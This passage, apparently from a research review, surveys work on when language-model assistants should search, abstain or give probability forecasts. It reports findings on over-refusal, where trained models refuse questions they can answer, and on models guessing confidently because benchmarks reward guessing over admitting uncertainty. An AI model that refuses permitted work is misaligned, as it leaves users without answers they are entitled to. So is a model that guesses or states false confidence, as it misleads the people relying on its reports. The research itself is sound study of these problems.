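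Searching can also do harm when no fact is missing. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, 2026) gave nine models answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones concerned the future or unsolved problems, rested on a false premise, or left out a needed detail, as in "What is the capital of Georgia?". With search, average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of responses to unanswerable questions that appropriately withheld a definite answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. That share was lowest for questions with a missing detail, at 22.0% with search. Retrieved passages also make models less likely to ask clarifying questions.

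Documents seldom mention what nobody knows, and only 13% to 22% of those retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. Six of the models responded appropriately at least 89% of the time when all the relevant evidence indicated that there was no answer, but at most 20% of the time when all of it seemed to support one. Telling these models that they could abstain raised the share of appropriate responses from 50.2% to 60.2%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.5 points.

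### Whether the passages are enough

After a search, the assistant has to decide whether it can answer from what it found. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls passages sufficient if they support some plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for "What country does Ali live in?", because Paris could be in France or Texas. It becomes sufficient if another passage mentions that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

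An assistant can apply this test before responding because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. But sufficient passages can still be false or leave an ambiguity unresolved. If one passage describes a Mia who plays basketball and another a Mia who plays volleyball, Joren and colleagues count them as sufficient for "What sport does Mia play?" because they cover both readings. The assistant still has to name both sports or ask which Mia the user means.

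The tested models, all from 2024 or earlier, abstained less often when given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Some of the drop is desirable, because passages supply missing facts. However, when the passages were insufficient, the models often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining.

Abstaining whenever passages are insufficient would discard many correct answers, since the leading models were still right in 35% to 62% of such cases. Some of these answers came from the model's training, some combined a fact from training with one from the passages, and some were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. Joren and colleagues instead combine the sufficiency label with the model's stated confidence to predict whether an answer will be wrong. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of the questions in HotpotQA, which often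 require combining several facts, this method raised its accuracy by more than 5 points over using confidence alone. On a harder dataset, the label added nothing for the smaller Gemma 27B.

An assistant that finds its retrieved passages insufficient can answer from memory if it is confident enough. Otherwise, it can search again with a different query and abstain if that fails. Joren and colleagues suggest using their test to decide whether to keep searching, but they did not try this.

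### Refusing questions the model can answer

Training a model to abstain can make it refuse questions it can answer, which Zhou and colleagues call over-refusal. They compared two training methods. R-tuning trains the model to reply "I don't know" to questions it gets wrong. In-context fine-tuning puts passages into the training examples. In one version, all the passages are irrelevant, and the model learns to answer correctly if it knows the answer and to refuse otherwise. A mixed version adds examples with a relevant passage among irrelevant ones, where the model has to answer.

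The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. Over-refusal is the share of known questions the model refused, and overall accuracy includes both right answers and proper refusals.

| Training | Over-refusal, ten irrelevant passages | Overall accuracy, ten irrelevant passages | Over-refusal, one relevant passage in ten | Overall accuracy, one relevant passage in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 29.0% | 0% | 86.3% |
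| R-tuning | 67.8% | 45.7% | 6.6% | 83.0% |
| In-context, irrelevant passages only | 27.0% | 62.0% | 17.1% | 78.7% |
| In-context, mixed | 2.0% | 46.0% | 0% | 82.7% |

When the model was given only irrelevant passages, R-tuning nearly doubled over-refusal. Overall accuracy still rose, because the model also refused more questions that it couldn't answer. In-context training on irrelevant passages reduced over-refusal and gave the highest accuracy in that setting, probably because it trained the model to ignore such passages. But it also made the model refuse more often when a relevant passage was present. The mixed version almost eliminated over-refusal, partly because it rarely refused any question.

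The untrained model did best when one passage was relevant. Its advantage over the models that refused more is probably larger than the table shows. This is because Zhou and colleagues kept the same list of questions that the model should refuse, so a refusal could count as proper even when the answer was in the passage.

They also compared the model's uncertainty with and without the passages, and used the result to choose whether to answer from memory, answer from the passages or abstain. With ten irrelevant passages, this cut over-refusal in the untrained model to 28.2%, compared with 77.0% for a single uncertainty threshold. Overall accuracy rose from 43.7% to 52.3%. The method needs answers to the same question with and without passages, so it doesn't save a search, but it can prevent bad passages from replacing a good answer.

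### Checking a lookup policy

A developer can test a lookup policy by running the same questions three times: with search disabled, with a search on every question, and with the assistant deciding for itself. Comparing the runs question by question shows errors that can't be seen in average accuracy. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly from memory and 60 when it always searches. Searching may have corrected 10 wrong answers and spoiled no right ones, or corrected 25 and spoiled 15. In the second case, a policy that searched only where it helped would get 75 right.

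| Measurement | Sign of too much searching | Sign of too little searching |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with and without retrieval | Turning search off doesn't hurt the questions the assistant searched | Forcing a search corrects many answers the assistant gave from memory |
| Searches per question | The number rises while accuracy stays level | The number stays low on facts newer than the training data |
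| Right answers lost to bad passages | Many losses on questions the model knew | Few losses, but many wrong answers from memory |

The developer should repeat each run, because random sampling alone will change some answers from right to wrong. If answers get worse even though the passages are sufficient, the model is misreading them, and a different search trigger won't fix that.

Xie and colleagues combine accuracy and cost in one figure, tokens per correct response. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. Each generated token counts as 1, each input token as 0.25 and each search as 500, based on typical commercial prices. They divide the total by the number of correct answers and appropriate abstentions. Across their nine models, search doubled this figure from 382 to 765. When they let o4-mini search more often, its accuracy on answerable questions stopped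 improving after about seven searches, but the cost kept rising. Its responses to unanswerable questions also got worse, which a test set with only answerable questions would not have shown.

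## When to decline to answer

An assistant that has searched without success, or has nothing to search, must decide whether to give its best guess. It may decline because the guess is likely to be wrong or because the question has no answer. For example, "Why did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity?" has no answer, because he won it mainly for explaining the photoelectric effect. "I don't know" is a suitable response when the assistant can't recall a composer, but for the Einstein question it would wrongly suggest that an answer exists, so the assistant should point out the false premise instead.

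### Why one confidence threshold is not enough

In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) sorts questions into three classes: answerable ones the model gets right, answerable ones it gets wrong, and unanswerable ones. Wagner tested five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on SelfAware, a benchmark that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, and gave each question two scores. The first is ordinary confidence, based on the probabilities of the words in the answer. The second comes from a probe trained to predict from the model's internal states whether the question is answerable.

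The table shows the average scores for the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, on a standardized scale where 0 is the overall average.

| Class of question | Confidence in the answer | Answerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, model right | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, model wrong | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Confidence separates right answers from the rest but hardly distinguishes wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions. It measures how plausible the words are, and a model can give a plausible answer to a question with a false premise. A confidence threshold therefore lets many unanswerable questions through unless it is so strict that it also blocks many right answers. The answerability score, by contrast, barely separates right answers from wrong ones.

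Wagner therefore sets two limits. A system may answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and show at most half of its wrong answers. The method chooses thresholds on one set of questions and checks them on a second. It certifies a policy if statistical upper bounds on both error rates stay within the limits, with 90% confidence overall. It uses a third set to measure how many of the model's right answers the policy lets through. Check marks in the table indicate certified policies.

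| Policy | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 1 of 8 ✓ | 3 of 8 | 3 of 11 ✓ | 5 of 16 ✓ | 7 of 17 |
| Answerability only | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 11 ✓ | 7 of 16 ✓ | 6 of 17 ✓ |
| Both scores merged into one | 7 of 8 ✓ | 6 of 8 | 8 of 11 | 13 of 16 ✓ | 8 of 17 |
| A threshold for each score | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 11 of 11 | 12 of 16 ✓ | 8 of 17 ✓ |

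On Llama 3.1 8B, separate thresholds let through 75% of the right answers, compared with 31% for confidence alone. Merging the scores did better by one question, but a merged score can't separate how often the system answers unanswerable questions from how often it gives wrong answers. The counts are so small that one question changes the coverage of right answers by 6 to 12 percentage points. The limit on wrong answers is also loose, and no policy met a tighter one. Wagner repeated the whole procedure on 100 random splits of the data, and it issued certificates in 68 for Llama 3.1 8B but only 18 for Gemma 2 2B.

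SelfAware also makes unanswerable questions too easy to detect. The probe's AUROC was 97% to 99%, but a simple classifier given only the words of the question reached 87%, because the unanswerable questions cover different subjects from the answerable ones. Wagner repeated the test on CREPE, a collection of real questions from a Reddit forum, about a quarter of which rest on a false premise. Probes on internal states scored 69% to 78% there, while confidence was close to chance at 49% to 58%.

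Asking the model to check premises is a poor substitute. Llama 3.1 8B never challenged a false premise when Wagner only asked for an answer. With an instruction to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound questions. When the probe selected which questions came with the instruction, the model challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. If a quarter of questions have a false premise, about half of the model's challenges would be justified with the probe, compared with 30% when every question comes with the instruction.

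### Why models guess

Models learn to guess partly because most tests don't penalize errors, so even a wild guess has a higher expected score than an abstention. For example, a guess at a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while an abstention is certain to score zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its grading scale may still rank an abstention below a fair answer with invented details. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a peer-reviewed version of the argument in *Nature*, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

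The paper traces the errors to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will make up at least 20% of the birthdays it gives. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but developers who want high benchmark scores have a reason not to do this. Search reduces the problem, but a guess still scores better than an abstention when the search fails.

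Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, provide experimental evidence for this argument. They trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. On CRAG, a set of factual questions, abstentions fell from 15.4% of responses to zero. Right answers rose by only 2.7 percentage points, while wrong answers rose by 12.7.

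A model may also guess when it has internal signs that it shouldn't. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured how strongly ten models favored answering over abstaining just before they produced the first word. This preference was generally weaker for unanswerable questions, but the models still favored answering 27% of them. The components that favor answering tend to act in earlier layers than those that favor abstaining, which are often too weak to reverse the decision. Amplifying the abstaining components reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised abstentions on answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%.

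### Rewarding abstention

R-Tuning (2024) trains a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it gets wrong. Wei and colleagues' version uses that reply as the label for a question when none of the model's 256 sampled answers is right, so every model needs its own labels.

TruthRL avoids these labels by changing the reward. A right answer scores +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. This is the earlier scoring rule with an error penalty of 1, so abstaining is better when the chance of being right is below 50%. Training favors the highest-scoring responses sampled for each question, so the model learns to answer if any of them is right and to abstain if they contain only wrong answers and abstentions.

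The table shows averages over four sets of factual questions, without retrieval. The right-or-wrong reward is the one that eliminated abstention on CRAG.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: right | Wrong | Abstained | Llama 3.1 8B: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
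| TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

TruthRL cut Llama's wrong answers by more than half and lowered its right answers by only about one percentage point. R-Tuning made Llama abstain almost as often but lowered its right answers by 12 points. Among the questions Llama answered, TruthRL raised accuracy from 38% to 60%, while R-Tuning left it almost unchanged at 37%. Some of R-Tuning's loss comes from its use of supervised training, since supervised training on the reference answers alone, with no abstentions, also lowered Llama's right answers to 24.8%.

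Wei and colleagues rank the methods by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, the same quantity TruthRL's reward measures. A model that always abstained would score 0. Without retrieval, only TruthRL averaged above 0, scoring 5.7 with Qwen and 10.5 with Llama. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, even TruthRL scored below 0.

### Higher accuracy from fewer questions

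A system can raise the accuracy of its answers by declining hard questions. Suppose it answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. If it instead abstains on the 30 hardest, where its success rate is 25%, the user avoids 22.5 wrong answers on average but loses 7.5 right ones. That leaves 52.5 right answers out of 70, so accuracy rises from 60% to 75%. Abstaining is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than a third as much harm as a right answer does good.

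Accuracy should therefore be reported with coverage, the share of questions the system answers, which fell from 100% to 70% in this example. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The second gives more right answers but also more wrong ones. These figures don't show which model is better at deciding when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

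Zhang and colleagues compare methods at the same coverage and split the error rate into parts. If the original model is wrong on a share *r* of all questions and the new system has coverage *c*, the error rate among its answers is

*r*/*c* − *A* − [(1 − *c*)/*c*] × *D*

where *A* is the number of wrong answers corrected minus the number of right answers spoiled, as a share of the questions answered. *D* is the share of abstentions that replace a wrong answer. In the example, *r* is 0.4, *c* is 0.7, *A* is 0 and *D* is 22.5/30, or 0.75, which gives an error rate of 25%. If training also corrected seven of the remaining wrong answers, *A* would be 0.10 and the error rate 15%, with no improvement in the choice of questions to decline.

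### Whether abstention needs training

Instead of training a model to abstain, developers can add a separate filter, like Moon's, that withholds low-confidence answers. Zhang and colleagues first applied such a filter to the models as they were before TruthRL training. When the filter used semantic entropy, 84.6% of its abstentions replaced wrong answers, compared with 84.3% for TruthRL. TruthRL still had a lower error rate because its training had also improved the answers, with a net gain equal to 5.1% of the questions answered.

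They then trained models only for accuracy and added a filter. The table gives error rates among the answers shown, averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions. Each row compares methods at the same coverage. The filter in the table is a probe trained on answers labeled right or wrong. UCPO is another reinforcement learning method, which adjusts the reward for abstaining during training.

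| Abstention training | Its error rate | Original model with filter | Accuracy-trained model with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The accuracy-trained model with a filter had the lowest average error rate in every row. Its lead over TruthRL is small and comes from one of the three models, Qwen3-8B. TruthRL did slightly better on average on the other two. The filter's clearer advantage is that a developer can change coverage by moving a threshold. Retraining TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 changed its coverage by less than five points in eight of nine cases. In the ninth, lowering the reward for abstaining reduced coverage, the opposite of the expected effect.

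*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* also favors selecting answers after the model has written them. The experiments used Qwen3-14B and confidence thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. A simple filter used the original model's judgment of whether its own answer was true, recalibrated on 500 questions. A learned selector, a separate copy of the model trained on 8,000 examples, judged the same answers. The score gives 0 for an abstention and penalizes errors more heavily at the higher threshold.

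| Method | TriviaQA: coverage | Error rate | Score | Natural Questions: coverage | Error rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Simple filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
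| Always abstain | 0% | none | 0 | 0% | none | 0 |

Reinforcement learning greatly improved on the prompt, but even its best variant scored below the simple filter on TriviaQA. The learned selector did best on both datasets, though on Natural Questions it would still have scored higher by never answering. It was trained and calibrated only on TriviaQA, so part of the problem is that confidence estimates don't transfer well between datasets. The reinforcement learning runs used only 504 questions each, and results varied between runs. Larger runs might have produced a better policy.

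Prompting alone is an unreliable way to get a model to abstain, though the form of the prompt matters. *Dr. No* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, found that an instruction to abstain when appropriate also increased needless abstentions. But a fixed "cannot answer" option can be effective. In *You Only Pass Once* (2026), a classifier trained to abstain on one dataset was 68.2% accurate on another, while the unchanged model reached 70.2% when the prompt listed "cannot answer" beside two possible answers. Trained abstention often fails to carry over to new subjects, and further fine-tuning can erode it, according to earlier findings cited in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026).

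A developer therefore doesn't have to train the answering model to abstain. A model trained for accuracy and paired with a good external estimate of confidence does about as well or better on factual questions, and is easier to adjust. The best estimates do require training on answers marked right or wrong. This evidence comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters, so the largest commercial systems may behave differently.

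The October comparisons also used only questions with known answers, so they don't test the second ground for abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues included questions with no definite answer and trained a small classifier on the model components behind the decision to answer or abstain, leaving the model unchanged. The classifier made the correct decision 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the model's own preference, and cut needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. An existing classifier that uses the model's internal states more broadly was correct 79.2% of the time, so most of the gain doesn't depend on finding those components.

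### Abstentions that could have been answers

R-Tuning loses some right answers through over-refusal, as happened in the earlier tests with irrelevant passages. Average accuracy among the answers given can hide these over-refusals because it excludes refused questions. A developer can look for them by making the system answer the questions it declined and checking how many it gets right.

Abstention is also premature when a lookup would have supplied the fact. Without retrieval, the TruthRL version of Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 68.5% of questions and answered 18.6% correctly. With retrieved documents, it abstained on 47.8% and answered 37.6% correctly, while wrong answers rose only from 12.9% to 14.6%. A test that rewards "I don't know" without offering a search tool can't detect when a model should have searched instead of abstaining. Some of Nguyen and colleagues' questions are unanswerable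 only because the dataset's creators removed a supporting document, which a search might find.

When a request is ambiguous, the user has the missing information. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a question about phones that a model takes to mean cellphones when the user meant landlines. The paper's definition of an error excludes such cases because the request alone doesn't show which kind the user meant. TruthRL's reward likewise has no separate value for a clarifying question, so it gives the model no incentive to learn when to ask one instead of abstaining.

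### What to include in an abstention

When an assistant declines to answer, it should say what information is missing and where the user could find it, because "I don't know" alone leaves the user no closer to an answer. For the song "Glad to Be Unhappy", the assistant could write, "I don't know who composed this song. The sheet music or a music rights database such as ASCAP's should list the composer." It should also mention any searches it has tried, so that the user doesn't repeat them.

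The assistant may know part of the answer even if it can't give all of it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* contrasts an invented date, "September 30", with the vaguer "Sometime in autumn". If the assistant is confident about the season, it can give that and say it doesn't know the day. The user may not need anything more precise.

If the question has no answer, the assistant should explain why rather than send the user to look for one, which would waste their time. For the Einstein question, it can correct the premise and then say what he won the prize for, which is probably what the user wanted to know. For an unsolved scientific problem, it can say that nobody has an answer yet and describe what researchers have established.

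These explanations can also be wrong. In Wagner's test of the instruction to challenge false premises, an automatic check confirmed a correct challenge for only 47% of the false-premise questions with Llama 3.1 8B and 61% with Qwen2.5-7B. Some of the remaining responses were valid corrections that the check missed, but others were confident inventions. An assistant that suspects a false premise but isn't sure of the correction can say which assumption it couldn't confirm. If it isn't sure that a particular document exists, it should suggest a type of source, such as the publisher's catalog, rather than make up a title.

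## Stating a probability distribution for chance outcomes

When an outcome depends on chance, the user may still have to decide what to do, and the best choice depends on the probability. A simple decision about rain shows how a single guess or "I don't know" can lead to a worse choice than a stated distribution would.

### The rain decision

Suppose the probability of rain is 0.3, protection carries a loss of 1 whether or not it rains, and being caught in the rain without it carries a loss of 5. Going unprotected has an expected loss of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so protection is the better choice. This holds whenever the probability of rain exceeds 1/5.

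| Response | What the user does | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| "No rain" | Goes unprotected | 1.5 |
| "30% rain, 70% dry" | Takes protection | 1 |
| "I don't know" | Takes protection only if he assumes a rate above 20% | 1 or 1.5 |

The user who acts on a guess of "no rain" loses more on average than by taking protection, even though the guess is right on seven days out of ten. A guess of "rain" would lead this user to the better choice, but only by luck. The same guess would harm a second user, who loses only 2 by getting wet, because the average loss is still 1 with protection and 0.6 without it. Both users can make the better choice if they have the distribution, and the assistant doesn't have to know what either of them stands to lose.

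A user who knew the weather in advance would pay for protection only on rainy days, for an expected loss of 0.3. The expected regret of the best choice is therefore 0.7, but no question or search can reduce it if the rain is a matter of chance.

### What training has to reward

Under the earlier scoring rule with a penalty of 2, "no rain" has an expected score of 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.1. This is higher than the 0 for abstaining because 0.7 exceeds the threshold of 2/3. With a penalty of 3, abstaining would be better. The rule doesn't score distributions, so no penalty leads the model to state one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes rewarding only correctness as a standard way to train reasoning models, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that models trained this way will be overconfident.

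A proper scoring rule scores the probability itself, and a model gets the best expected score by reporting its actual probability. The most common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the true probability is *p* and the model states *q*, the expected penalty is

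*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term on the right comes from chance, and the model can't change it. The second is zero only if *q* equals *p*. With *p* = 0.3, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.3, 0.25 for stating 0.5, 0.30 for stating 0 and 0.70 for stating 1.

The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes false certainty much more heavily. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0 on a rainy day receives an infinite penalty, so developers usually cap the penalty.

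Even with a proper scoring rule, the training method can make a model's probabilities inaccurate. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning, samples several responses to the same question and scores them. It then subtracts the average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested GRPO on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with a known rate of "yes" answers. The model was only a table of adjustable probabilities, which they trained with the logarithmic score. With standard GRPO, it moved to the lowest available forecast for every category with a rate below 50% and to the highest for every category with a rate above 50%. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, was 0.239. When they removed the division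 by the standard deviation, the error was 0.002. Accuracy was 75% in both cases, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

The division causes this because its effect depends on the outcome. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) shows that it replaces the true probabilities with distorted ones, which are found by dividing each outcome's probability by the standard deviation of the scores under that outcome, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.3 and a model's forecasts cluster around that value. Their Brier scores vary about 2.3 times as much if it rains as if it stays dry, so the division gives rainy days less weight in training. Training then pushes the forecasts toward about 0.15, and this target falls further as they approach it. At 0.15, the user with the 20% threshold would already leave the umbrella at home.

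Bereket and Leskovec found the same problem when they trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene-editing experiments. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

### Training on news events

Real events rarely come with a known probability, but a proper score can be computed from just the forecast and the outcome. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) built 8,041 yes-or-no questions from news between July 2024 and January 2026, such as whether a named candidate would win an election. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B received summaries of articles published before a cutoff date and stated a probability. They trained it with five proper scores, leaving out the division by the standard deviation, and tested it on 965 held-out questions. The table shows three of the five scores.

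| Score used as the reward | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Beta(8,8), most sensitive near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 |

The events happened in 28.5% of the test questions, so a forecaster who gave that figure every time would get a Brier score of 0.204. The original model improved on this by 0.018 and the best trained models by 0.039. Training with the Brier score or the logarithmic score led to about the same overall accuracy, but the model trained with the logarithmic score had less random variation in its forecasts, which matters to a user who sees only one of them. Turtel and colleagues used one base model and, for the main comparison, one training run per score, so the smaller differences may not replicate.

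Ye and colleagues also trained a model to find the evidence. GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, searched a news archive and forecast 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. It forecast most events on several dates before the outcome, using only articles available by each date. After training, its Brier score on later events fell from 0.731 to 0.626, and its most likely outcome was right 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. These Brier scores add up the errors for all possible outcomes and can reach 2, so they aren't comparable with those in the table. Equal probabilities for every outcome would have scored 0.771, only slightly worse than the untrained model. The trained model's forecasts were still less accurate than the crowd's.

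The remaining error may come from missing relevant evidence or from drawing the wrong probability from the evidence found. Ye and colleagues separated the two by giving the trained and untrained models the same articles. The trained model's Brier score was 0.058 to 0.060 lower than the untrained model's. Replacing the articles found by the untrained model with those found by the trained model lowered scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the improvement therefore came from better probabilities. Part of it was a general change in how the model forecasts, since the trained model's score was still 0.035 lower when neither model had any articles.

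### Samples, stated probabilities and frequencies

It is easy to confuse three quantities when a model answers a question about chance.

| Quantity | How to measure it | Example for rain |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the model's samples | Ask the same question many times and count the answers | "Dry" in ten replies out of ten |
| Stated distribution | Read the probabilities in a single reply | "30% rain, 70% dry" |
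| Frequency in the world | Count how often it rains on days with the same forecast | 30 days out of 100 |

A model's stated distribution, the distribution of its sampled answers, and the frequency of outcomes in the world can differ without any fault in the model. A model that replies "30% rain" every time has a semantic entropy of zero, although the weather is uncertain. A model that must name a single outcome can reasonably say "dry" every time. Counting samples is therefore a poor way to estimate the chance of rain. The entropy method also fails to separate chance from ignorance. Users act on the stated distribution, so it should match the frequency in the world.

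Models are bad at producing random outcomes even when the prompt gives the distribution. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 1,000 draws from each of 15 distributions, then tested whether the draws fit. When a model wrote all the draws in one reply, the median pass rate was 7% and the best model's was 40%. When each draw came from a separate call, ten of the 11 models failed on every distribution. The test is strict, but an ordinary random number generator would nearly always pass it. For example, a simulated coin that should land heads 70% of the time fails if its share of heads is outside roughly 66% to 74%.

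Models often fail to sample from a distribution that they can describe correctly. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), models stated the target distribution correctly in their reasoning, then picked numbers such as 7 and 42 too often. Asked to pick evenly among "left", "right", "up", "down" and "fire", they seemed to pick "up" more often than the others. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 70B could recognize a coin's bias from flips generated by a Python program but could not produce flips with that bias. An assistant that must choose at random should therefore run code that calls a random number generator, which Zhao and colleagues describe as common practice. If the user asks for the odds, the assistant can state them without running code.

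### Whether a model can describe its own samples

A model might also try to report the spread of its own answers without sampling them. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, tested this with a measure called SelfReflect. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a question 50 times and separately writes one summary of the answers it considers possible.
2. The software takes a new answer from the model and hides one word.
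3. A second model predicts the hidden word twice, once from the 50 answers and once from the summary.
4. The score is the distance between the two predictions, averaged over many words and answers. A low score means that the summary carries much the same information as the answers.

The researchers applied it to factual questions and compared four ways of producing the summary. The simplest was to use the model's ordinary answer, which mentions no alternatives. The scores below are in thousandths.

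| Model | Ordinary answer | Prompt to list all possibilities | Reasoning, then summary | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

Asking these models to describe their uncertainty made the description less faithful than the ordinary answer. Models trained to reason did no better. On 36% of all questions, Qwen2.5 72B's samples all agreed, but the summary it wrote after reasoning named several possible answers. The ordinary answer had the opposite fault, naming only one answer on the 46% of questions where the samples differed. Sampling first and then summarizing worked for almost every model, but with 20 samples it took about three times as long as an ordinary answer.

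A faithful summary shows only what the model believes, so if all 50 samples contain the same error, a perfect summary repeats it. It also can't replace a forecast, because if every sample predicts dry weather, the summary has to present dry weather as the only outcome the model considers possible.

### Fabricated evidence and unpredictable outcomes

An assistant can recognize that nobody can predict an outcome and still make a prediction when it sees professional-looking data. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, tested 12 models on questions about future prices, sports fixtures and rain. Each model could answer with a probability, call a search tool that had no information about the future, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal calls any answer a commitment. The main set had 40 questions about whether a share price would be higher ten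 trading days later, and the correct answer to half of them was "yes".

The table shows the proportion of responses that were commitments as the prompt included more data. The full panel for stocks included technical indicators such as moving averages, which traders use to look for trends.

| Questions | No data | Current and earlier value | Full panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 6.5% | 14.8% | 54.0% |
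| Cryptocurrency prices, 30 days ahead | 9.4% | 22.6% | 34.7% |
| Next sports fixture | 4.2% | 29.2% | 36.8% |
| Rain, ten days ahead | 9.1% | 5.6% | 55.7% |

To find out whether the information or its appearance caused this, Aggarwal replaced the data in the panels. On a separate set of 24 price questions, the models committed 37.6% of the time with a real panel, 38.3% when the six main indicators came from an earlier date, and 36.8% when everything in the panel except the asset's name was false but internally consistent. The baseline was 24.5%, using prompts with a short panel that gave the price, its recent change and two indicators. Aggarwal describes the baseline in places as having no panel, but the comparison measures the effect of a longer one. In another test with seven of the models, the rate rose from 0% with no indicators to 50.0% with seven indicators.

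The averages include large differences between models. In the experiment with false data, most of the increase came from three Claude models. Sonnet 5's rate, for example, rose from 4.2% with the short panel to 62.5% with the real one and 70.8% with false indicators. Three other models nearly always committed and four never did, although one of those four mostly gave unreadable output.

Several controls narrow down the cause:

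- With a panel for a different company, commitment on the share questions fell to 3.5%, so the models did check whether the data was relevant.
- On questions that the panel could settle, such as whether an indicator was above 42.6, the models never declined and got 99.9% of their answers right. They could read the panels.
- When an instruction made the models first classify whether anyone could know the answer, commitment with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of the same length to be thorough lowered it only to 47.6%.

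Aggarwal counts declining as the correct response and giving any probability, even 50%, as a failure. But if a price is as likely to rise as to fall, 50% is a useful answer for a user who has to make a decision. Only 7.5% of responses to the full panel gave a probability at least 15 points away from 50%, so most of the probabilities given were close to 50%.

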